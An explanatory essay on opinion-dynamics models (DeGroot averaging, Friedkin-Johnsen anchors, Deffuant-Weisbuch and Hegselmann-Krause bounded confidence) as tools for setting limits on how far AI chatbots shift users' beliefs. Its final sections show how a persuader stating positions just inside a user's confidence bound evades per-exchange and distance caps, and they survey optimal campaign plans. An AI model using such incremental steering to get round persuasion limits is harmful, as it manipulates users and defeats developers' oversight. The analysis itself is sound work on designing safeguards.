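# Bounded-confidence and reputation-weighted opinion dynamics as models for limiting AI persuasion

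## Opinion models and what a limit on persuasion would cap

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's opinions change as they hear one another. Its models represent each group member's opinion as a number and use a rule to update those numbers each round. Psychologists and statisticians published the best-known early rules between the 1950s and the 1970s. Sociologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists have since added many more, mostly to explain why some groups come to agree and others stay divided.

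The same models might help with the newer problem of how far a developer should let a deployed AI system, such as a chatbot, shift its users' beliefs. In bounded-confidence models, people respond only to views within a certain distance of their own, which suggests an AI system should argue only for positions near the user's. In reputation-weighted models, people respond to a source in proportion to the trust it has earned, which suggests an AI system's influence should rise and fall with its record.

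Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems shifted political attitudes more than elite competitive debaters did, and raised more than three times as much in extra charitable donations as professional canvassers did. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, so even a small average shift in one direction could change many people's views.

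### Opinions, weights and the DeGroot rule

In these models, an opinion is a person's position on one question, written as a number x between 0 and 1. For the proposal that a city should ban cars from its centre, 0 means complete disagreement and 1 means complete agreement. The number does not record the person's reasons.

An update rule is the formula that gives a person's next opinion from their present one and what they hear. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, build every model in their survey from an update rule, a set of starting opinions and a network of who hears whom. An influence weight is the share of a person's next opinion that comes from a given source. One person's weights add up to 1, so Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, treat them as a finite resource that each person divides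 between themselves and others. Any weight a user gives to an AI system therefore leaves less for friends, newspapers or the user's own present view.

The simplest update rule is repeated averaging. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed it in 1974, generalising a 1956 model by the social psychologist John French. In symbols,

x(t+1) = W x(t),

where x(t) lists everyone's opinions in round t and W is the table of weights, with one row per person. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, works through a case with three people, who might as well have names:

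| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Ana starts at 1, and Ben and Cleo start at 0. After one round, Ana moves to 1/3, the plain average of the three opinions, and Ben moves to 1/2, halfway between his own view and Ana's. Cleo stays at 0 because she gives Ana no weight and Ben also started at 0. After the second round, Ana is at 5/18, Ben is at 5/12, and Cleo is at 1/8 because Ana's opinion has reached her through Ben. If the averaging continues, all three approach 3/11, or about 0.27.

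That 3/11 is Ana's long-run influence, the share of the final group opinion that traces back to her. Ben and Cleo have 4/11 each. These shares depend only on the weights, so if Ben had started at 1 and Ana and Cleo at 0, the group would have ended at 4/11. Wolitzky also states that a group always reaches agreement if influence can travel from every person to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one person keeps some weight on their own opinion.

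Most real groups seem to meet those conditions, yet many of them do not agree. Proskurnikov and Tempo quote the psychologist Robert Abelson, who asked in the 1960s "what on earth one must assume" to get a community that stays split. One possible answer is a confidence bound, and another is an anchor.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen rule

In the DeGroot rule a starting opinion matters only through its effect on the first round. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, assumed instead that whatever formed a person's opinion in the first place, such as their circumstances or the groups they belong to, goes on acting in every later round. In its simplest form their rule is

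x(t+1) = λ x(0) + (1 − λ) W x(t),

where λ is the weight of a person's own starting opinion. This pull is the anchor. At λ = 0 the rule reduces to DeGroot's, and at λ = 1 nobody ever moves. (Readers who go to the literature should watch the letter: Proskurnikov and Tempo, like Shirzadi and colleagues, use λ for a person's openness to influence, which is 1 − λ in this notation.)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo keep the same weights but each has an anchor of 1/2. They now settle at 15/23, 5/23 and 1/23, or roughly 0.65, 0.22 and 0.04. All three have listened to one another and Ana has moved considerably, but their disagreement is permanent. Friedkin and Johnsen concluded that sociologists do not need separate theories of influence for conformity and conflict, since one process can produce either. Proskurnikov and Tempo add that experiments with small and medium-sized groups support the rule, and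 they cannot report such support for many other opinion models.

For a limit on AI persuasion, the useful case is a smaller one: a single user and an AI system that states the same position s in every exchange and does not budge. Let β be the share of the user's next opinion that comes from the AI system. The rule becomes

x(t+1) = λ x(0) + β s + (1 − λ − β) x(t).

Suppose a user starts at 0.4, an AI system argues for 0.8, and β = 0.1. Without an anchor, the user is at 0.44 after one exchange and 0.66 after ten, and eventually reaches 0.8. With an anchor of λ = 0.2, the first exchange has the same effect, but the user is only at 0.468 after the second and 0.488 after the third, and settles at about 0.53. In general, the user moves a fraction β/(λ + β) of the initial distance, here one third. Friedkin and Johnsen derived the equivalent result that, for any pair in which only one party listens,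 the final change is a constant proportion of the initial gap.

The anchor also pulls the user back after the AI system stops sending messages. If the user's present opinion takes over the AI system's share of the weight, the remaining shift shrinks by a fifth each round, and after ten rounds the user is back at about 0.41. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) accounts for this effect in simulations where language models play the members of a population exposed to rival campaigns. The starting opinion re-enters each round with weight λ, and every run ends with several rounds without campaign messages to show whether a campaign's gains last.

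### Describing influence and limiting it

A researcher who uses one of these rules descriptively claims that people's opinions move this way, and data can refute that claim. A developer who uses the same rule prescriptively sets a limit on how far a system may move its users' opinions, and data alone can't show that the limit is wrong.

Both uses are old. French wanted a measure of social power, the ability of one member to steer a group, while DeGroot wanted a procedure for experts with different probability estimates to reach a joint one. Philosophers have continued in DeGroot's direction. Hartmann, Martini and Sprenger (2009), in *Consensual Decision-Making Among Epistemic Peers*, used a related averaging model to study how people should resolve a disagreement, and proved a result in favour of equal weights among people who treat one another as equally good judges. But these recommendations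 are for people who have decided to pool their views, which someone who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal has not done.

A description of how people influence each other does not establish how far an AI should be allowed to influence them. Suppose experiments showed that people ignore any view more than 0.3 away from their own. A developer could not justify a limit of 0.3 merely by calling it the natural range of human influence, because the finding would leave open whether moving people within that range does them any good. Fitting the limit to each user would be worse, since it would let the system move the most easily influenced people furthest, and they are presumably the people a limit ought to protect first.

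The equations also have no term for truth. If one user moves from 0.2 to 0.7 after reading sound trial data about a drug, and another moves from 0.7 to 0.2 after reading an invented statistic, the model records a shift of 0.5 in both cases. The averaging rule doesn't generally describe sensible learning either. Wolitzky notes that repeated averaging typically lacks a foundation in rational learning, and presents it as a rule of thumb. Justifying a limit therefore requires a premise from outside the model, such as one about the user's autonomy or about fairness between political sides. Once someone has chosen a limit, the model can show its consequences.

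### Persuasion and manipulation

The most common outside premise is about the method of persuasion. Persuasion is changing someone's belief or behaviour through communication, and manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. Most writers hold that manipulation wrongs the person even when the result is harmless.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to change what users believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the way users make decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead describes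 manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". A message that openly plays on a reader's fear of loss could be manipulative under the first definition but not the second, because it may exploit a bias even when the reader fully understands what it is doing.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same conversation. Most of a long chat with an AI system could be just as mixed.

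This difficulty is the best argument for capping the size of a shift as well as policing the method. Applying a cap doesn't require classifying each sentence, and the cap still offers some protection when honest arguments lead someone astray. El-Sayed and colleagues also give an example of this, in which a person is persuaded, on good grounds, to give a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

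There is also a strong argument against a cap. A user who is nearly certain that antibiotics cure influenza should change their mind substantially and quickly, and a cap would keep them wrong for longer. Limits on the size of opinion shifts look most defensible on contested questions, where the developer has no agreed answer to rely on, and as an addition to a ban on manipulation. They would be a poor substitute for such a ban because they would still allow lies that shift opinion only slightly.

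### Four quantities a limit could cap

The question "How far may the system move people?" can have at least four meanings, and each corresponds to a number in the case of one user and one AI system. The values below are for the user who starts at 0.4 with an anchor of 0.2.

| Quantity | In symbols (ignoring sign) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the AI's stated position and the user's opinion | s − x(t) | 0.4 at the start |
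| Weight the AI carries | β | 0.1 |
| Shift per exchange | x(t+1) − x(t) | 0.04 in the first exchange |
| Total shift over time | x(T) − baseline at time T | about 0.13 in the long run |

A developer can directly restrict the stated position s, which is part of the system's output, if it knows roughly where the user stands. Users determine the weight, mostly without noticing, and a developer can at best affect it indirectly, for instance by making the system express more doubt. The two shifts are outcomes that somebody has to measure or estimate.

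In the first exchange the shift is β times the distance, so capping both β and the distance also caps the shift. But a cap on the shift per exchange does not limit the total. At 0.01 per exchange, thirty exchanges could add up to 0.3. El-Sayed and colleagues highlight this risk in long conversations, where persuasion can proceed in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments". *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which deals more with changes in what people want than in what they believe, therefore sets two limits, a maximum shift per step and an influence budget B, which caps the total over a stated period.

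The total needs a baseline, an estimate of how the user's opinion would have developed without the influence being measured. If reading the news would have moved the user from 0.4 to 0.45 anyway, and the user ends at 0.53, the belief shift is 0.08, not 0.13. *Constructive Alignment* sets this baseline by comparing the system's policy with a reference policy, and allows that the right reference depends on context. Sometimes it may be a system that intervenes as little as possible.

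The descriptive model now has some work to do. Suppose a developer decides, for reasons of its own, that the total shift in the example must stay below B = 0.05, with a flat baseline at 0.4. The long-run formula then requires

β ≤ λB / (d − B),

where d is the initial distance of 0.4. With λ = 0.2, the AI system's weight has to fall from 0.1 to just under 0.03. Without an anchor no positive weight would do, because an AI system that kept repeating its position would eventually bring the user all the way to 0.8. The answer is also sensitive to the estimate of λ. If the user's true anchor is 0.1 and the developer has assumed 0.2, the same cap on weight lets through a total shift of almost 0.09, close to double the budget.

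## How bounded-confidence models work

In a bounded-confidence model, each person averages only the opinions within a distance ε of their own, and this confidence bound can keep a community split. Two research groups, one in France and one in Germany, independently developed models based on this idea around 2000, and most later work on bounded confidence builds on theirs.

### The two founding rules

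In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, two people meet at random in each round. If their opinions xᵢ and xⱼ differ by less than ε, each moves towards the other:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + w [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + w [xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)]

If the difference is ε or more, neither moves. The weight w (most papers write μ) is at most 0.5, and at 0.5 the two meet halfway. With ε = 0.2 and w = 0.5, people at 0.4 and 0.5 both move to 0.45, while people at 0.4 and 0.7 stay where they are.

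Deffuant, Neau and colleagues introduced this rule in 2000 in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, as part of a European project on agricultural policy. They reasoned that people whose opinions are too far apart "do not even bother to discuss", because of a lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (2001), Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues added another interpretation, in which ε measures how uncertain a person is, so someone unsure of their view takes a wide range of other views seriously. The interpretations differ when a person hears a distant view anyway. If ε only describes who talks to whom, that view might still change their opinion, but if ε describes their uncertainty, it should not.

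In the Hegselmann-Krause model everyone updates at once. Each person adopts the average of all opinions within ε of their own, including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/nᵢ) × the sum of xⱼ(t) over everyone with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε,

where nᵢ is the number of people in range. This amounts to a DeGroot rule with a new table of weights in every round, which gives equal shares to everybody in range and nothing to anybody else. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), point out that the matrix methods that solve the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen rules stop working once the weights depend on the opinions. They therefore studied the model largely by simulation.

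The two rules also affect the group average differently. A Deffuant-Weisbuch meeting does not change the pair's average, so if everyone has the same ε, only outside influence can move the average of the whole group. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, the average can drift without outside influence, because a person with few others in range gives each of them more weight than a person with many does.

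### A group of five

Suppose five people start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule.

| Round | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.533, 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.308, 0.308, 0.377, 0.377, 0.494 |
| 3 | no change | 0.373 for everyone |

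With ε = 0.15, the person at 0.1 hears the one at 0.2 but not the one at 0.3, so moves to 0.15. The two people at the upper end hear only each other and meet at 0.65. After the second round, the group forms two clusters 0.45 apart, and people in one can no longer hear people in the other.

With ε = 0.36, the people at 0.3 and 0.6 can hear each other, which keeps the group connected. The person at 0.3 averages 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and stays at 0.3, while the person at 0.6 moves to 0.533. In the second round, these two hear all five opinions. After that round, the opinions span less than 0.19, so in the third round everyone hears everyone and they agree at about 0.373, slightly below their starting average of 0.38.

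The outcome changes abruptly at ε = 0.3. For any ε from 0.1 to just under 0.3, the group ends in clusters at 0.2 and 0.65. At 0.3, the two middle people become linked, and the group agrees at about 0.369. A difference in ε too small for any survey to detect can therefore decide whether the person who started at 0.7 ends at 0.65 or about 0.37.

### From many clusters to one

Hegselmann and Krause ran the same rule on 625 random opinions. With ε = 0.01, 38 different opinions remained. With ε = 0.15 people ended in two camps, and with ε = 0.25 they reached consensus.

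The two camps form even though the starting opinions contain no gap, so that anyone could in principle influence anyone else through a chain of people with intermediate views. Hegselmann and Krause traced how this happens with evenly spaced opinions and ε = 0.2. People at the extremes have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards and bunch up with those slightly closer to the centre. Each bunch then attracts people from the thinly populated middle. In the sixth round the gap in the middle exceeds ε, and after that it can't close because the people on each side average only among themselves.

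In the pairwise model, Deffuant and colleagues estimate the number of large clusters as roughly the whole-number part of 1/(2ε). A cluster absorbs opinions up to ε away on either side, so clusters end up about 2ε apart. This formula gives five clusters at ε = 0.1 and two at ε = 0.2.

*Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) collects the thresholds for very large populations whose opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1. A single central cluster dominates the Deffuant-Weisbuch model once ε exceeds about 0.27, although tiny groups survive near the extremes until ε reaches 0.5. The Hegselmann-Krause threshold is about 0.19 in Lorenz's calculation and 0.22 in another. Mathematicians have proved much less than the simulations suggest. *A straightforward proof of the critical value in the Hegselmann-Krause model* (Li, 2024) shows that the probability of consensus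 approaches one as the group grows, but only for ε ≥ 0.5.

These numbers also apply only when everyone can hear everyone else. Lorenz reports that the Hegselmann-Krause threshold rises from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 on a social network where the average number of contacts does not grow with the population. Predicting whether a real community will split therefore requires knowing who hears whom and what opinions people start with, as well as ε.

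### Hegselmann's reassessment

Widening confidence, by raising ε, can split a group that agreed at a smaller value. The 2002 simulations had seemed to show that wider confidence steadily brings people together, but Hegselmann (2023) withdrew that conclusion in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, writing that he and Krause had "completely overlooked a crucial feature of our model". The transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", as Lorenz had described in 2006.

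A group of eight shows how a larger confidence bound, ε, can prevent consensus. One person starts at 0.1, one at 0.48, one at 0.8 and five at 0.9. With ε = 0.40, the person at 0.48 is at first too far from the five at 0.9 to be influenced by them. That person moves only to 0.46 and keeps the person from 0.1 connected to the rest, so after four rounds all eight agree at about 0.76. With ε = 0.43, the five influence the person at 0.48 immediately. That person jumps to about 0.74, too far away to keep connecting the person from 0.1, who has reached only 0.29. The person at 0.29 stays there alone while the other seven settle at about 0.81.

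Hegselmann's new method works because, for a given set of starting opinions, only certain values of ε make a difference. Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, explains how to find them. The first is the smallest gap between two neighbouring opinions. The next is the shortest distance that ever separates two people who ignore each other when the whole process runs with that ε. Each later value is found in the same way from the one before it. For the group of five above, the full list is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1/3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Molignini gives a proof that the list is always finite, so a researcher can go through every possible process for a given start and check whether a larger ε ever breaks a consensus.

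The method works only with exact fractions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.8 minus 0.7 comes out slightly above 0.1, so a program with ε = 0.1 would cut a link that should exist. One lost link can change the final clusters, as it does in the group of five at ε = 0.3. Hegselmann expects the reassessment to affect many applications of the model. A limit on AI persuasion that depended on simulated thresholds would be one of the more vulnerable applications, because its designer would have to claim that some value of ε and the values near it are safe.

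Molignini also proves that multiplying all the starting opinions and ε by the same factor leaves the process unchanged. An ε of 0.2 therefore has meaning only relative to the scale used to measure opinions. Suppose one survey about cars runs from "no restrictions" to "a total ban", and another covers only the upper half of that range. The same tolerance for disagreement would be 0.2 on the first scale and 0.4 on the second.

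### Different bounds for different people

The founding models give everyone the same confidence bound, ε, which few people think is realistic. *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics* (Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues, 2024) classifies the alternatives by whether the bound varies between people and whether each person's bound is the same in both directions. With an asymmetric bound, someone might listen to views up to 0.25 to the right of their own but only 0.1 to the left. When Hegselmann and Krause gave everyone an asymmetric bound like this, the group's average opinion moved in the favoured direction.

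When people have different confidence bounds, influence can run one way. A person with ε = 0.4 is influenced by someone with ε = 0.2 whose opinion is 0.3 away, but does not influence them. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 192 people with ε = 0.2 and eight with ε = 0.4. At first the 192 formed two clusters, near 0.35 and 0.75, while the eight moved around in between. But the eight kept pulling slightly on both clusters, which merged after about 12,000 meetings. The number of clusters therefore depended on the narrow bound in the short run and the wide bound in the long run.

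A group with a mixture of two confidence bounds can reach consensus even when each bound alone is too narrow to produce it, as with Lorenz's example of 0.11 and 0.22 in the pairwise model. But Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, warns that open-minded people can pull one closed-minded cluster towards another, so the whole group may end near an extreme. This doesn't happen in the pairwise model with a uniform bound because the group's average opinion stays fixed, but the average can change when bounds differ.

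An AI system that always states the same position has a confidence bound (ε) of zero. Other people's opinions don't change its position, but it may influence anyone whose bound includes that position. People with the widest bounds would be the easiest for it to influence, and they also connect groups with different opinions.

A person's bound may also change over time. In another experiment by Weisbuch and colleagues, each exchange made people more certain, which narrowed their bounds. The bounds started at ε = 0.5, which would have produced consensus had it stayed constant. Instead, people began to converge but stopped influencing one another before they finished, and most ended in two clusters, at 0.42 and 0.60, with many stragglers.

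### Gradual decline and noise

A sharp cut-off is also hard to believe. Someone who gives full weight to a view 0.149 away presumably does not give zero weight to one 0.151 away. *Hierarchical Consensus Formation Reduces the Influence of Opinion Bias* (2012) uses a more general formula in continuous time:

dxᵢ/dt = the sum over all j of κ(xⱼ − xᵢ) × (xⱼ − xᵢ),

where the function κ sets the strength of influence at each distance. The standard model is the case in which κ is constant up to ε and zero beyond it. A researcher can replace it with any curve that falls gradually.

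Lorenz's survey covers two versions of the pairwise model in which influence declines gradually, and describes their results as "quite similar" to those with a cut-off. That is right for the short run, but the long-run result is different if influence never falls to zero. For example, if everyone in the two clusters at 0.2 and 0.65 averages all opinions with weights that fall off as a bell curve, exp(−(distance/0.15)²), each person gives a member of the other cluster about a ten-thousandth of the weight they give a member of their own. The clusters hardly move for a long time, but they merge after roughly 240 rounds. Whether a split is permanent or only long-lived depends on the far tail of the curve, where influence would be hard to measure in any experiment.

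Noise has a similar effect. Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, describe bounded confidence as "a critical theoretical ingredient" in explanations of lasting clusters, and the clusters do not last if people occasionally ignore the bound. For example, each of the five people might have a one-in-a-hundred chance per round of listening to everybody, however far apart their opinions are. If someone in the upper cluster does this twice before anyone else moves, they go from 0.65 to 0.38 and then to about 0.33, which is within 0.15 of the lower cluster. Eventually everyone reaches the same opinion, and listening to everybody then changes nothing.

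Random changes in the opinions themselves, such as those caused by a news story or a bad day, have less predictable effects. They can move a person across the gap between clusters, but they can also break up a group that already agrees.

In the strict version of the model, a source outside someone's bound has no influence. If influence instead declines gradually as opinions differ more, or if the bound occasionally lapses, the source has a small influence that can still add up.

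### The latitude of acceptance

Psychologists had a similar idea decades before these models. In their 1961 book *Social Judgment*, Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland described each person as having a latitude of acceptance, the range of positions they find tolerable, and a latitude of rejection, the range they find objectionable, with a neutral zone between them. The confidence bound ε is roughly the distance from a person's own opinion to the edge of the latitude of acceptance. Social judgement theory also gives a reason for ε to vary, since people who care strongly about an issue tend to reject more positions on it.

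A view that a person rejects has no effect in a bounded-confidence model, whereas social judgement theory allows it to push the person further away. Some modellers have added this repulsion to the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule. According to Lorenz's survey, simulated people at the extremes then got stuck there, while those in the centre clustered much as they did without it.

Under plain averaging, a very distant opinion moves people more than a nearby one does. Under bounded confidence it has no effect, and in models with repulsion it pushes people further away.

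### Tests on people

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, compared these predictions in two laboratory experiments at the University of Groningen. Students rated their opinions from 0 to 100 on issues without a correct answer. They then saw one other person's opinion on an issue and rated their own again. The first experiment covered 617 exchanges among 89 students.

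People moved more towards the other person's opinion when it was further from their own, and the relationship was roughly linear. On the scale from 0 to 1, the fitted curve implies an average shift of about 0.02 when the other opinion was 0.2 away and about 0.13 when it was 0.6 away. Some people moved away from the other opinion, but mainly when the two already almost agreed and so had little room to move closer.

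In the second experiment, 100 students took part in 850 real-time interactions. In some rounds the researchers tried to make participants dislike their partner, for example by revealing that the partner had betrayed them in a game or sent them an insulting message. Liking fell, but after the first message only 8.7% of opinions moved away from the partner, compared with 7.4% in the ordinary rounds. The relationship between distance and opinion shift was less regular than in the first experiment. In the ordinary rounds, the fitted shift rose only from about 0.05 to 0.08 as distance increased from 0.2 to 0.6, then climbed again. The researchers still regard a straight line as a good approximation.

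Takács and colleagues also tested directly for a confidence bound. More than half of the opinions in their second experiment did not change after the first message, but lack of change was most common when the views were close, the opposite of what a bound predicts. Opinions stayed the same in 75.2% of the quarter of exchanges with the smallest distances, 50.5% of the second quarter, and 50.8% of the more distant half. Differences in ε between people can't reconcile these results with a cut-off, because the share of unmoved people should still rise with distance as more of them pass their own limit.

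This is the best evidence here against a fixed cut-off, but it comes from a narrow setting. The participants were anonymous students who could assume the other person was also a student. Little was at stake, and they had no way to avoid the other opinion. The experiments therefore count against ε as a description of how people respond to opinions they hear, but leave open whether it describes whom people choose to listen to in ordinary life, where they can leave a conversation or never start one.

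The psychologist Ilan Yaniv found that people give less weight to advice the further it lies from their own first estimate, which supports a gradual decline in weight rather than a sudden cut-off. More distant advice can still produce a larger shift. For example, if the weight falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while the distance doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the shift grows from 0.06 to 0.08. Takács and colleagues cite an experiment on factual guesses that found the same straight-line pattern as theirs. Bernardo and colleagues cite recent work on small groups and large social media networks in which people seem to average the opinions they hear, although the weights are hard to infer. That work supports the averaging that the model shares with DeGroot, but provides little evidence about the cut-off.

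Survey data could in principle test bounded-confidence models outside the laboratory, but a good match to the distribution of opinions would be weak evidence. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule can also leave a population permanently divided, without any confidence bound, so it might fit the same distribution. Data that follow the same people over time are more informative because they show who moved and how far. In *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023) fitted a model to both opinion distributions and transitions. Even then, surveys rarely record whose opinions each person heard between two interviews, which is the information most needed to estimate ε.

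For a limit on AI persuasion, how influence changes with distance matters more than the exact value of ε. Suppose an AI system argues for 0.8 to the earlier user, who is at 0.4. If the user had a firm bound of 0.3, the message would have no effect, and a rule against arguing for such distant positions would be unnecessary. If the user instead averages as before, the message moves them twice as far as a message at 0.6 would. The experiments between people favour the second description, in which users would need a limit on distance to protect them from distant positions.

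## Why a confidence bound does not stop a persuader who plans ahead

In the standard models, everyone states what they believe, but a speaker with a goal may do better by stating something else. If listeners ignore distant views, the speaker can state a position just inside their confidence bound, wait for them to move toward it, and then state one slightly closer to the goal.

### Small steps to a distant position

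Suppose a user at 0.2 has a confidence bound of ε = 0.1 and moves halfway to any stated position up to and including 0.1 away. (This is the Hegselmann-Krause rule for one user and one source that does not listen.) A source that states 0.8 has no effect, however often it repeats the message. But suppose the source always states a position 0.1 ahead of the user's, and never goes beyond 0.8:

| Exchange | User before | Source states | User after |
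|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Each later exchange halves the remaining distance to 0.8.

No exchange moves the user by more than 0.05, so a cap of 0.05 on the shift per exchange would not block any of them. A stricter cap only slows the process. With a cap of 0.01, the source can state positions 0.02 ahead of the user's, and the user reaches 0.75 after 55 exchanges. Restricting the system to positions within 0.1 of the user's own, as bounded confidence seemed to suggest, would not help either, because the source in the table already follows that rule.

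Without an influence budget, a developer who wanted to hold total influence to 0.05 over 1,000 exchanges would need a per-exchange cap of 0.00005, which is far too small to measure.

The example assumes a firm bound, but the experiments by Takács and colleagues gave little evidence that one exists. Without a bound, the source could state an opinion of 0.8 from the start and bring the same user past 0.75 in four exchanges. Small steps would then persuade more slowly, and would be useful mainly for getting around a limit on step size or distance.

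### The campaign problem

Planning is harder when one statement reaches many people. Hegselmann, König and colleagues studied this as the campaign problem in *Optimal Opinion Control* (2014). Their model adds one strategic agent to a group of ordinary voters. In each period the agent states any opinion it likes, and the voters treat that opinion as sincere. The agent aims to have as many voters as possible hold opinions inside a target interval when the campaign ends.

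Their test case has 11 voters, with opinions spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 1, who follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.15. Each voter picks the nearest of three options, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The agent campaigns for the middle option, so its target is the range from 0.375 to 0.625. Without a campaign, four voters settle at about 0.2, three at 0.5 and four at about 0.8, so the middle option gets three votes.

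The best possible result is three votes after one period, four after two, five after three, and six after four, five or six. With ten periods, the agent can win all 11. For seven, eight and nine periods, Hegselmann and colleagues found plans that win eight votes but could not establish whether a better plan exists, even though they had chosen numbers that looked simple.

Most of the difficulty comes from the bound's sharp cutoff. If the agent's statement is slightly off, it reaches a different set of voters, and the error carries into every later period. One early plan won ten votes in ordinary computer arithmetic, but only four when the researchers recalculated it with exact fractions. Extending a plan doesn't work well either. In one random test case, the best result was five votes after two periods, three after three periods and seven after four.

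Several standard search methods failed to find the ten-period plan that wins every voter. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best plans, never got more than nine votes, and planning only three to five periods ahead won six to eight. The successful search was limited to statements at the edge of a chosen voter's bound, which pull that voter as hard as possible, and statements at the centre of the target. The order in which the winning plan pulls the voters has no obvious pattern.

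None of this protects the voters for long. Hegselmann and colleagues proved that an agent with enough time can always bring all n voters into the target, in at most

(2n + 1)/ε + 2

periods, as long as the starting opinions and the target are at least ε from the ends of the scale. The proof gives a simple method. The agent keeps stating a position ε above the lowest voter until all the voters are within ε of one another. It then states the midpoint between the highest and lowest voters, which brings everyone to the same opinion, and leads the whole group to the target in steps of up to ε/(n + 1). For one user with ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees success within 32 periods. What is hard is finding the best plan for a short deadline.

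Under the DeGroot rule, the agent has much less to plan. If every voter gives it some weight, it can repeat a position inside the target until their opinions reach the target.

### Sincerity as a constraint

Hegselmann and colleagues ask whether their work puts the manipulation of public opinion on the research agenda. They reply that campaigns with good aims face the same problem, as when a health agency decides which vaccine sceptics to address first. They also argue that professional disinformation agencies will learn these methods anyway, so public knowledge of them protects people. But they admit that their strategic agent chooses its statements without regard to truth.

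They consider a constraint that would let the agent state only opinions within some threshold of its true opinion. They doubt anyone would want a threshold of zero, since people sometimes argue from a premise they do not share.

If a source must stay within h of its true position, it can't directly influence anyone more than h + ε from that position, where ε is the confidence bound. A cap on step size can't impose this limit. With ε = 0.1, a source whose true position is 0.8 would need h to be at least 0.5 to begin moving a user at 0.2. For an AI system, however, somebody would first have to decide what counts as its true opinion.

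Glendinning, Gomes and Wolfram (2025), in *What is the optimal way to lie?*, use a penalty for insincerity in place of a fixed threshold. Their speaker can state a different opinion to each listener, and one version of the penalty rises with the square of the gap between the stated and true opinions. When the penalty is small, the best strategy under bounded confidence is to stay at the edge of each listener's bound until everyone has reached the speaker's goal. When it is large, the speaker gives up on the most distant listeners. In the single-user example, the first exchange would incur the largest penalty, because the source has to state 0.3 while its true position is 0.8. A large enough penalty would therefore prevent the first step.

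### A message that moves at a steady speed

The persuaders discussed so far choose each statement based on their listeners' current opinions. Bautista (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics in Bounded Confidence Models with Manipulative Agents*, studied simpler persuaders whose message follows a path fixed in advance. Earlier work on constant signals and charismatic leaders used speakers who never change position, but Bautista's manipulators all state the same opinion, move it by an amount v each round, and ignore everyone else.

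Suppose K manipulators address N people who share one opinion and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule. Together the manipulators have a weight of β = K/(K + N). If the gap between the message and the people is g, the next gap is

(1 − β)g + v.

This settles at v/β. Bautista proves that the manipulators keep their influence indefinitely if they start within ε of the people and

v ≤ βε = Kε/(K + N).

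If the persuaders move faster, their message eventually leaves the people's bound and the people stop following. With one source and one user, β is 1/2, so at ε = 0.1 the highest speed is 0.05 per exchange, the same as in the table. A smaller weight or a narrower bound lowers the highest speed but does not stop the movement.

The condition also explains how manipulators can lose their followers. In one simulation, 100 people had a confidence bound of 0.05, and eight manipulators moved from 0 to 0.875 (values converted from Bautista's −1 to 1 scale to a 0 to 1 scale). The manipulators gathered followers along the way until the group became too large to keep up, and then left it behind. According to the formula, eight manipulators can hold at most 24 followers if they cover that distance in 70 rounds, 56 in 140 rounds, and 88 in 210.

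In another simulation, 100 people started with opinions between 0.2 and 0.8, and the manipulators moved theirs from 0.2 to 1 over 80 rounds. With ten manipulators, the final opinions ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. With 15, they ranged from about 0.57 to 1, and 21 people ended at the extreme of 1.

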